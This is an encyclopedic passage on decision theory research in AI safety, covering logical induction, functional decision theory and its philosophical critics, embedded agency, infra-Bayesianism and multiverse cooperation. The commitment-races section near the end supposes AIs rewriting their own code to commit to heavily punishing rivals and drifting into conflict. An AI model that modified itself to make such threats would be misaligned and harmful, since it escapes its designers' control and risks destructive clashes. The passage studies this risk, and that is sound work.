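The advisers' doubt about deep learning became the main objection to the whole programme. Developers train a neural network on examples or rewards until it performs well, rather than writing down its rule for choosing, and nobody knows in detail how it reaches its outputs. Critics pointed out that UDT did not help anyone understand the game-playing systems AlphaGo and OpenAI Five. They knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, such as AIXI, to find or fix a fault in a working AI.

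MIRI's defenders replied that the people who built those game-playing systems had relied on probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory, so a better theory of agency might be just as useful to later designers. They also argued that more capable agents should behave more like ideal ones, since an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through a series of trades that each look good to it. The critics accepted that an advanced AI would probably avoid such losses, but they did not think this meant it would internally calculate the expected utility of every act, as the agents in MIRI's theories do.

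Some researchers preferred to train AIs to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such an AI could learn human rules of thumb and check with people when unsure, so nobody would first have to define an ideal decision. Defenders of MIRI's approach could answer that a method copied from people might fail once the AI became much more capable than its teachers. Neither side had much evidence, because few researchers had yet studied how well such training would work for very capable systems.

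Part of the dispute was about timing. If nobody could build powerful AI without MIRI's theory, delaying the research would do little harm, because powerful AI would be delayed too. The research mattered most if people could build powerful AI without the theory but could not make it safe without it. In that case, the research had to produce something usable before powerful AI arrived. Critics who expected deep learning to lead to powerful AI soon thought this was unlikely.

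The two sides also had different ideas of what success would look like. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, a summary of the public debate about highly reliable agent design (HRAD), begins by saying that it is not even clear what the disagreement is about. In one of the cases it describes, researchers only need to become less confused, so that they can predict and fix problems in AIs that other people build. In another, they find an exact theory and use it to build an agent they understand. The differences between neural networks and ideal agents are a more serious problem for the second plan, because the researchers would have to replace machine learning or make it follow their equations.

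## What did MIRI's decision theory work produce between 2014 and 2020?

Dai's updateless theory lacked a way to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that nobody has worked out yet, or an account of what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output. Between 2014 and 2020, MIRI's researchers made a great deal of progress on the first problem and much less on the second. They also presented their theory to philosophers, most of whom did not accept it.

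### A forum for the mathematics

On 4 November 2014, Benja Fallenstein opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website MIRI had built for technical discussion. Anyone could read it, but at first only invited members could post. According to *Welcome new contributors*, many early users came from LessWrong or the private mailing list on decision theory. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) announced the public launch on 18 March, and outsiders could now contribute. The moderators wanted to limit the site to MIRI's research problems and warned that they might close discussions of general machine learning, effective altruism or human rationality.

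One of the first results Fallenstein planned to post was about agents that follow UDT by searching for proofs. Every decision theory fails on some problem that is "fair" in a certain formal sense. But for any provably fair problem, a proof-searching agent succeeds if its limit on proof length is high enough. The designer therefore has to know the problem before choosing the limit. The agent also needs a proof of what each act would bring about, and in most situations it could only make an informed guess.

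### Prices for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't help with such guesses, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from her beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since a true statement follows from anything. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement that implies it. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

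Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow program proves theorems one after another, and the prices change from day to day. A sequence of prices is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. ("Efficiently computable" means roughly that the time needed to work out each day's trades doesn't grow too fast.)

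This condition forces the prices to follow patterns. Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7", for later and later digits that nobody can yet calculate. About a tenth of these sentences are true, so a trader could sell a share in each and make an average of 20 cents per share forever. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents. Similarly, if shares in "this program will print 0" and "this program will print 1" cost 60 cents each, a trader can sell both for $1.20 and never pay out more than $1. A logical inductor learns to avoid such mistakes, often long before anyone could run the programs.

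Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an ordinary computer program can generate these prices. In outline, the program simulates a growing list of traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing. The shorter paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the general result that a logical inductor exists for any program that supplies the theorems.

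Logical induction looked like the "mathematical intuition" missing from Dai's theory, since a logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements about what programs will do. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own probabilities. Researchers could now define an agent that used a logical inductor and prove theorems about its choices. Open Philanthropy cited an outside machine learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction as one reason for its larger grant to MIRI in 2017.

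The algorithm is impractical, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge. It wastes computing time, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful bound on how long that takes. It also doesn't make decisions, so researchers still had to build a decision theory on top of it.

### What went wrong with the agents

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, explained why this was difficult. He began with the choice between $5 and $10 that had troubled Slepnev. The agent uses its logical inductor to estimate how much it will get if it takes the $5 and if it takes the $10, then picks the option with the higher estimate. Garrabrant showed that such an agent can take the $5 forever. A rich trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10, with the bet called off if it takes the $5. The bet makes the $10 look worthless, so the agent takes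 the $5, and the trader gets his money back and can make the same bet the next day. As with the spurious proofs, the false belief survives because the agent never takes the $10 and so never tests it.

A common fix is to make the agent explore. Whenever the inductor's probability for an action drops below a small threshold, the agent takes that action. The trader then loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every time. But an agent that makes many decisions may do something disastrous while exploring.

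Exploration also misleads the agent about predictors. Garrabrant added a bonus of $100 multiplied by the inductor's probability that the agent will take the $5. An agent that reliably takes the $5 gets about $105, while one that reliably takes the $10 gets little more than $10. However, the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus is the same whichever act the agent tries. The agent therefore learns that the $10 is always worth $5 more, takes it, and loses nearly all of the bonus. Slepnev had made a similar objection to random acts when he was working with proofs. He now pointed out that his agents with a halting oracle didn't need the rule about performing acts they had ruled out, and suggested that the problem came from approximating the oracle. Another researcher replied that an inductor could handle the simple $5 and $10 problem if it gave probability 1 to everything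 already proved. That doesn't help when no proof is within reach and the agent has to generalise from experience.

Garrabrant's other obstacle resembles counterfactual mugging. The agent knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, that a much more powerful predictor does not. The agent chooses between $5 and $10 as before. If the bit is 1, it also gets $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

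| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

The agent ends up with the first policy. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so it takes the $10, and when the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. Garrabrant thought this happens all the time. People who have no secret sometimes refuse to answer a harmless question so that a refusal won't give them away when they do have one, and poker players bluff for a similar reason.

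A UDT agent would choose the second policy by using the probabilities it held before it learned the bit. But a logical inductor doesn't form its beliefs by updating a fixed prior, so Garrabrant's agent has no suitable prior to return to. It could use its prices from an earlier day, but someone would have to decide which day. Dai's UDT2 had run into the same difficulty over how much an agent should calculate before it commits. Logical induction had largely supplied the probabilities UDT needed, but it hadn't shown how an agent could be updateless about mathematics.

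### Functional decision theory

In 2017, MIRI presented its older ideas to academic readers. It announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, in March, and Yudkowsky and Soares followed with a longer paper in October. Both papers put forward functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome.

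The theory relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence", which generalises the link between Yudkowsky's two calculators. Systems that compute the same function both depend on its output, even if they share no physical cause. Two calculators that happen to be pink are only correlated, because nobody would learn anything about the other by painting one green. Ordinary causation counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence.

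Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as two versions of one formula. V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, and "do" is the same intervention on a graph that TDT uses:

- **CDT:** choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(my act = a), observation = x)
- **FDT:** choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(output of my decision function on x = a))

FDT takes the idea of setting a computation's output from TDT, and its treatment of the observation x from UDT. The agent uses her observation only to identify which output she is choosing, so by this formula she pays in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer her to choose a whole policy, as in UDT1.1, but they leave this out to keep the paper simple, since they believe it matters only when several agents are involved.

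FDT was mostly a clearer statement of ideas from 2009 and 2010, with new arguments against the older theories. In the best of these arguments, a woman meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he will come for her tomorrow. He has already predicted perfectly where she will be. She can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and she values survival at $1,000,000. A follower of FDT reasons that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

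A follower of CDT treats Death's location as independent of her choice. Whether she expects to stay or flee, she would rather do the other. James Joyce's solution is for her to settle on a 50.05% chance of staying. Both options then look equally good, at 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500. Now suppose she can buy a coin for $1 whose toss even Death cannot predict. Tossing it would give her a real 50% chance of surviving, worth $500,000 less an average of $500 for the journey, which is also $499,500. She therefore refuses to spend the dollar, even though she knows she will die without the coin.

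FDT needs a graph that shows what else would change if a mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for drawing one. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They argue that people manage such reasoning in practice, since mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. That is a reason to hope for a method, but an AI's designers would still have to find it.

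Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on all "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They could not make this claim exact. For example, a game might punish any player who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories may win. The game seems unfair, but they have no general rule for turning it into an equivalent test of the other theories.

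### What philosophers made of it

Yudkowsky and Soares submitted their paper on functional decision theory to a philosophy journal, and Wolfgang Schwarz was one of its referees. He recommended that the journal accept a resubmission after major revisions, but they had already revised the paper once, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz published most of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* in 2018. He denied that the paper was rejected because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders. He thought the main reason was that it was not as clear or accurate as it could have been.

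Schwarz's most damaging complaint was about the missing graph. When mathematicians argue by contradiction, they accept everything that follows from a false supposition. If FDT works the same way, then supposing, falsely, that it recommends two boxes implies that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. Slepnev had faced the same problem with "P implies Q". Schwarz asked why the agent could not instead suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of person who takes two boxes. He also criticized the paper for neglecting earlier work, including Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*.

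Schwarz disputed the claim that followers of FDT do better. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you, and you know you will never be in such a situation again. Refusing can be the right choice under FDT, because people who refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz replied that you have already received one and can no longer avoid it. People in your position who pay do far better than those who don't. Yudkowsky and Soares also count all the people who never received a threat because they would have refused. Both comparisons can be accurate, so comparing outcomes doesn't settle which one matters for someone who has already been threatened.

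Schwarz agreed that an engineer might care about the wider comparison, but he proposed keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in would also deter blackmailers, and one who cared about her twin would cooperate with her. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought that problem hardly ever arises in real life. This is a reasonable answer for people, but it is weaker for programs that others can copy and run. Another drawback is that changing what an agent wants changes what she does in every other situation.

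Schwarz's own counterexample is about a man deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, while a follower of CDT in his place stays childless and happy. One commenter objected that if every ancestor had faced this choice, the story would require infinitely many ancestors. Another reply, popular on LessWrong, was that a person who receives a threat can't be sure she is real, because she might be the hypothetical version of herself whose behaviour the blackmailer is predicting. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real.

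The philosopher William MacAskill published another critique on LessWrong in September 2019, after Carl Shulman suggested a quick attempt to find out why academic decision theorists and the rationalists disagreed. *A critique of functional decision theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an agent who must choose one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because it predicted that she would choose the right one. If it had predicted that she would choose the left, it would have left both boxes empty. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends that she take the left box, even though she can see the bomb in it.

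Defenders of FDT accept this. An agent disposed to take the left box saves $100 in almost every case and dies in one case out of 10^24, so the disposition has the higher expected value unless she values her life at more than $10^26. They compare the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people think the agent should pay after she is safe. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb, so she knows what each box will do to her, and he thinks any sensible theory should then recommend the box with the better result. Neither side can dismiss the case as unfair, since the predictor responds only to what she would do.

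MacAskill also argued that there may be no fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator prints a minus sign only where an ordinary one would not. The two machines calculate different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same things if the foreign calculator's users read it as marking positive numbers. The foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases, but FDT needs a definite answer about whether the two machines run the same algorithm. This problem is more basic than how to draw the graph, because it raises doubts about which nodes the graph should contain.

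*Cheating Death in Damascus* did better with the journals. In November 2019 MIRI reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version. The 2017 workshop paper by Levinstein and Soares had said that EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract dropped the word "fatal". Philosophers have since recognized FDT as a position, though few have adopted it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) lists it among the theories that agree with EDT about Newcomb's problem, and argues against EDT on other grounds.

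### Agents inside their own world

In 2017 MIRI began keeping much of its newer research private, but it still published explanations of the problems. The AI Alignment Forum launched on 29 October 2018 and took over the posts from MIRI's older forum (Habryka 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The first part of *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, appeared there the same day, and a paper version followed in 2019.

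In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant compare a man playing a video game with a robot that lives inside its world. The player can treat the game as a box that turns button presses into results. The robot is made of the same material as everything around it, is smaller than the world it has to understand, and can alter its own parts. They trace four groups of problems to this difference: how to choose, how to model a world larger than oneself, how to build a trustworthy successor, and how to stop one's own parts from working against the whole. *Embedded Agency* solved none of these problems, but it gave newcomers a reason to see decision theory as part of a larger subject. Garrabrant went on to develop two frameworks that are not decision theories: Cartesian frames (2020), which describe the boundary between an agent and its environment, and finite factored sets (2021), an alternative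 to Pearl's account of causation.

Demski returned to the choice between CDT and EDT in *Dutch-Booking CDT: Revised Argument* (2020). A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. He argued that an agent is vulnerable to one if her causal estimate of an act's value differs from her estimate conditional on performing it. For example, suppose that an undecided follower of CDT faces Newcomb's problem and thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

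1. A bookmaker offers her 2 cents for a ticket that pays him $1 if the opaque box is full. The deal is off unless she takes both boxes. If she does take both, the box has only a 1% chance of being full, so she expects the ticket to cost her 1 cent, and she sells it.
2. As she chooses, he offers an identical ticket for 40 cents to anyone who takes both boxes. She thinks her act can't affect the contents, so she still puts the chance of a full box at 50% and values the ticket at 50 cents. She takes both boxes and buys it.

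The two tickets cancel out, so she loses 38 cents whatever is in the box. She loses it even if she foresees the second offer, because each deal still looks profitable by itself when she has to decide.

She can escape if she becomes certain that she will take both boxes, since both of her estimates then fall to 1%. The argument therefore doesn't apply to acts that she is sure she will reject, as in the $5 and $10 problem. It does cover more theories than its title suggests, because Demski counted TDT here as a form of CDT, on the grounds that it too evaluates acts by something other than ordinary conditional probability. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he used the result as one constraint on a broader account of counterfactuals.

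### Planning for the worst case

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who was a MIRI research associate, and Alexander Appel took a different approach in a series of posts that began in August 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent learns reliably only if one of its hypotheses describes the whole world correctly. An agent inside the world can't hold such a hypothesis, because the world contains the agent itself and perhaps predictors that are more complicated than it is. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave things open. It might say that every second digit in a sequence is 0 and nothing at all about the others. Formally, the hypothesis is a set H of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy π that does best in the worst case:

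maximise over π the minimum, over every μ in H, of E(U | π, μ)

This gives a way to handle Newcomb's problem without asking what would be true if a computation had a different output. The agent's hypothesis leaves the prediction open. Kosoy and Appel then stipulate that the agent receives infinite utility whenever its act contradicts the prediction. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

| | Box is full | Box is empty | Worst case |
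|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Two boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. It never receives the infinite payoff, but assigning that payoff to the impossible combinations keeps them from being the worst case. When the agent observes something, it also keeps track of the utility at stake in the possibilities it has ruled out, so its later choices agree with its original policy, as UDT requires.

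The method can fail when the prediction is about a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees that the second box is full. If that box is empty, the agent never sees it full, so nothing the agent does can contradict the prediction. The worst case is therefore an empty box, whatever the agent plans to do if it sees a full one. The method works if there is always a small chance that the agent will see a full box.

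Kosoy and Appel have developed infra-Bayesianism further than most of MIRI's other decision theory work from this period. In 2021 they extended it to agents that reason about which computations the universe is running, and called the result infra-Bayesian physicalism. They then showed how quickly infra-Bayesian agents can learn. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) analyzes a gambler who repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose odds she can never fully determine, and Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the analysis to a much wider class of problems.

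## Who else in AI safety worked on decision theory?

While MIRI looked for a general theory of ideal choice, a few researchers elsewhere applied decision theory to narrower questions. They asked how copies of one person should bet, how an agent should plan several moves ahead, whether people have a reason to help strangers in distant parts of the universe, and how powerful AIs might end up fighting one another. Most of them knew MIRI's work, but they were more willing than MIRI to build on evidential decision theory (EDT).

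### How should copies bet?

Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that studied threats to humanity's long-term future. He took up the Sleeping Beauty problem in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and somebody tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday, takes a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. "Halfers" say she should put the chance of heads at 1/2, since she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, since heads accounts for only one of three awakenings that feel the same.

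Armstrong pointed out that settling this would not tell Beauty what to do. Suppose that each time she wakes she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants as much money as possible in total. The most she should pay depends on her probability, but also on whether she takes into account that her other self will make the same choice. EDT tells her to do so, and causal decision theory (CDT) tells her not to:

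| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 50p | 67p |
| Thirder | 67p | 80p |

A halfer who follows EDT therefore bets like a thirder who follows CDT, and nobody could tell them apart by watching them bet.

Armstrong solved this by asking what Beauty would want on Sunday. If she plans to pay £x at every awakening, she loses x on heads and gains 2(1 − x) on tails, so her expected gain is 1 − 1.5x. She should therefore commit to buying at any price below 67p. By this test, the thirder who follows EDT pays too much. She would buy at 75p, although on Sunday she would expect that plan to lose 12.5p.

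The right price also depends on what Beauty cares about. If she wants to maximize her average gain per awakening, tails is worth only 1 − x to her, so she should pay no more than 50p. Armstrong concluded that many disputes about probability in such cases are really about how much copies value each other.

Identical copies can be sure that they will choose alike. Armstrong introduced "self-confirming linkings" for agents who are only similar and can't be sure of this. These are beliefs about how two agents' choices are related that come true if both agents hold them. In a prisoner's dilemma, "we will both do the same" is self-confirming, because two players who believe it will both cooperate. Two players who believe "we will do opposite things" will both defect, so that belief is not self-confirming. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming belief about itself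 and anyone who would do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probability of the coin. For example, if each of two Beauties has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p extra, they can safely assume that they will decide alike when the price is below 67p or above 72p, but not in between.

Armstrong acknowledged that the belief "our choices are independent" is also self-confirming, and that followers of causal decision theory (CDT) hold it. Agents can also disagree about which linking to adopt when different ones favour different people, a bargaining problem he set aside. In the 2017 revision of his paper, he described anthropic decision theory as the version of updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) for problems with copies.

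The theory tells Beauty how to bet, but not what to believe about the coin. Other researchers kept such beliefs and tried to use them to change what CDT recommends. Hal Finney had suggested in 2002 that a follower of CDT might take one box in Newcomb's problem if she thought she could be inside the predictor's simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines more generally whether suitable beliefs about where she is could lead a follower of CDT to the policy that looks best in advance. In one version, she assigns probabilities to her own future acts as well as to her present situation.

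### Planning several moves ahead

Sleeping Beauty faces the same simple choice each time, but most agents see the result of each action before choosing the next. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out what CDT and EDT recommend to such an agent when it is also part of its environment. Marcus Hutter had earlier devised AIXI, the ideal agent that Yudkowsky criticised in 2003 for being unable to reason about itself.

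They found one natural way to extend CDT and two ways to extend EDT. A follower of EDT can treat only her next act as evidence about the world, or she can treat her whole policy as evidence, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. A follower of CDT doesn't treat the acts she is still choosing as evidence, so the distinction makes no difference to her.

Their example is a variant of the smoking lesion problem in which a parasite makes people fond of cats. The agent may meet a kitten, which she would enjoy stroking. Beforehand, she can pay a doctor to test her for the parasite and remove it. Suppose that half of all agents have the parasite, that 80% of those who have it and 20% of the rest would stroke a kitten, and that she is sure to meet one. Under both versions of EDT, she will leave the kitten alone. If she treats her policy as evidence, she can infer this before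 seeing the doctor, so she puts her chance of infection at 20% and may decide not to pay for the test. If she treats only her next act as evidence, she still puts the chance at 50% when she considers the doctor, so she is more likely to go. An agent who follows CDT sees the doctor and strokes the kitten.

The evidential agents do better in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay $300,000 to sign a contract that requires her to pay another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the prediction hasn't been made yet, since the penalty will make her take one box. She leaves with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. An EDT agent would take one box anyway, so she saves the $300,000. But if she could look into the opaque box for free before choosing, she would refuse, because she knows she would take both boxes after seeing what was inside.

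Everitt and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, judged a theory by whether its followers win. CDT fails that test in the Newcomb cases and EDT fails it in the parasite cases, so they concluded that neither was the final answer. They mentioned timeless decision theory (TDT) and UDT as attempts at something better, but noted that nobody had yet formalized either. Their own models are also limited, because they represent only causal links and so leave out the logical link between an agent and an opponent who runs the same code.

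### Helping strangers in other universes

Caspar Oesterheld wrote about links of that kind at the Foundational Research Institute (later the Center on Long-Term Risk), a small group that aimed to prevent large-scale future suffering. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) begins with a variant of Hofstadter's game. Twenty players who think alike must each choose between adding $2 to everybody else's winnings and taking $5 for themselves. They get $5 each if they all take the money and 19 × $2 = $38 each if they all give, so a player whose choice is strong evidence of what the others will choose should give.

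Oesterheld did not think this argument mattered much on Earth, where people reason differently from one another and usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. But many physicists believe that the universe is infinite, or that there are many universes. If so, there are a vast number of civilisations that can never contact ours, and some of their members probably think about such problems the way we do.

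He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can do 1 unit of good by her own values, or 100 units by the values of distant agents who care about things like art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares only about art and interesting things lives in a world with plenty of both and a great deal of neglected suffering. If the first agent's generosity is evidence that the second will be generous too, each has a reason to serve the other's values, although neither will know what the other did.

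Besides a large universe and correlated choices, the argument needs agents who meet five conditions:

- They care about the state of the world, and not only about their own acts or experiences.
- They care about what happens in places they can never reach.
- Others can work out what they value.
- They can do something for other agents' values.
- Everyone ends up better off if they all cooperate.

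Agents can cooperate even if they can't help those who help them. If A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A, all three gain when they reason alike. Pretending to cooperate is useless, because it is evidence that the others are pretending too. Oesterheld concluded that all such agents should maximise the same weighted sum of everybody's values. For people on Earth, this meant encouraging ordinary cooperation and moral reflection. He thought the most important step might be to ensure that future AIs reason correctly about decision theory, so that they could make these bargains much better than people can.

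Critics can most easily attack the assumption that the choices are correlated. With two players, if each is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, cooperating is worthwhile only when the benefit to the other is more than 1 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.67 times what the cooperator gives up. The choices of humans and aliens are presumably much less correlated than that. Oesterheld answered that the number of aliens makes up for the weak correlation. If an agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by 1 percentage point, she can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

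This answer works only if she resembles agents with other values about as much as she resembles those who share hers. Suppose that half of the billion share her values, and that each cooperator gives up 1 unit by his own values to produce b units for the other side. Her cooperation is then evidence of 5 million extra cooperators on each side. By her values, she loses 1 unit, her allies lose 5 million, and the extra cooperators on the other side produce 5 million × b. She gains if b is even slightly above 1. But if her choice is ten times better as evidence about her allies than about the others, b has to be above 10. In the extreme case, her choice is evidence only about near-copies of herself, who share her values, so she has nobody to trade with.

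Oesterheld replied that agents can share a way of making decisions without sharing values. He observed that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, a writer known for his work on reducing suffering, both reject purely causal reasoning but want different things. This shows that the combination is possible, but two people who took part in the same debates are weak evidence about minds on other planets. In his own example, where the benefit is 100 times the sacrifice, his argument would hold even with a fairly large bias towards allies. Real opportunities may offer a smaller benefit for the same sacrifice, especially since people can only guess from evolution and human psychology what distant agents value.

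Others have since developed the idea under the name "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists follow-up papers, including a mathematical model by Johannes Treutlein and a discussion by Lukas Finnveden of whether the idea applies to AIs, both from 2023. The subject is no longer a research priority at the Center on Long-Term Risk, where it began, according to the Center's *Overview*.

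### A wager in favour of EDT

MacAskill and colleagues, including Oesterheld, argued from the size of the universe for following EDT even if it is probably wrong. *Timeline of decision theory* mentions MacAskill's earlier theory of how to choose when you are unsure which decision theory is correct. The basic idea is to weigh each decision theory by how likely it is to be right and how much is at stake according to it, much as a person might insure against an unlikely fire.

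In a charitable version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds medicine for one patient, and an opaque box holds medicine for ten if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. If the predictor is perfect, taking only the opaque box is better by nine patients according to EDT, while taking both is better by one according to CDT. An agent who is 90% confident in CDT finds the two options equally good, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1.

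If the universe also contains a million other agents who face the same choice and will decide as she does, the difference is still one patient under CDT, since she affects nobody else's choice. Under EDT it is about nine million, so she should take one box even if she thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that EDT is correct. The wager works only if she cares about distant patients, because a purely selfish agent gains nothing from what her counterparts do.

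The wager concerns how much would be at stake *if* EDT were correct, so a causal decision theorist can't answer it by objecting that her million counterparts will do what they do regardless, and that counting their patients as her stakes already assumes EDT. She has a better objection to the rule for combining the theories. Under that rule, a theory she considers almost certainly false determines what she does, simply because so much would be at stake if it were true. Any other improbable theory with still larger stakes would determine her choice in the same way. And if the universe is infinite, both options may lead to infinitely many cured patients, so she would need a way to compare infinite totals before she could use the rule.

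### Racing to commit

Agents that can predict each other can also threaten each other. Yudkowsky encountered this in 2009 as the problem of "who acts first". Daniel Kokotajlo named it and discussed it more fully in *The Commitment Races problem* in August 2019.

Like Yudkowsky, he compares it to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. With some illustrative payoffs, the first driver gets:

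| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0 | −1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1 | −10 |

A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel leaves the other driver to choose between −1 and −10, so she swerves. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

A driver who waits to see what the other does gets −1 if the other has committed and 0 if neither has. If the other commits with probability p, waiting is worth −p and committing at once is worth 1 − 11p, so committing is better whenever p is below 10%. If each driver thinks the other is too sensible to throw away the wheel, and so puts p below 10%, both will throw theirs away.

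Computer programs could make such commitments by rewriting their own code, without having to see each other first. An AI that thinks for long enough may work out that its rival has already committed, which gives it a reason to give in. It can avoid this by committing before it has thought about the rival, but then it knows very little about what it is committing to. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then change themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. Because they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, each could see the other's punishment as more bullying, and neither could back down.

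This is a serious difficulty for UDT, because an updateless agent protects itself from threats by choosing a policy before learning anything. Two such agents can start with different beliefs and choose policies that clash. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues this and adds that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can determine when the agent should let its choice depend on what others do. The agent has to decide that from its prior, before it knows whether paying attention to others will help or hurt it.

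*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that an agent that blindly commits to demanding everything has no real power. Either it is as stupid as a rock, or a more intelligent being created it after making commitments of its own, in which case others can deal with the creator. This is a good reason not to reward people who build stubborn machines. But an AI that ignores stubborn machines has itself committed to a policy, and two AIs may disagree about which demands are fair. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each agent could withdraw after seeing what the others had chosen. This would work only among agents who accepted the delay, and they might then race to exploit the rules for withdrawing.

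At the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jesse Clifton made such failures part of a wider research agenda on conflict between advanced AIs. He drew on game theory and political scientists' explanations of war. War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful settlement should be better for both. Suppose two AIs dispute something worth 100, each would lose 20 by fighting, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. But if each privately believes it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects 60 from a fight, and no division of 100 will satisfy both. They may also fight because neither can trust the other to keep to a settlement.

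Clifton wanted to know when AIs could make credible promises and threats, which bargaining methods would avoid disaster, and how developers could train systems to use them. Decision theory was part of this because an AI's choice to make or resist a threat may depend on whether it treats its decision as evidence about its opponent's. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a later document from the same centre, describes commitments as both an opportunity and a danger, because two AIs could each promise to cooperate if the other makes the same promise, but they could also lock themselves into incompatible demands.

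### How this work differed from MIRI's

MIRI's staff mainly wanted to become less confused about reasoning. Oesterheld cared which decision theory an AI would use, because an AI that reasoned only about causes would pass up the trades he described. Clifton worried about disasters that could arise from interactions between AIs, even if each served its designers perfectly.

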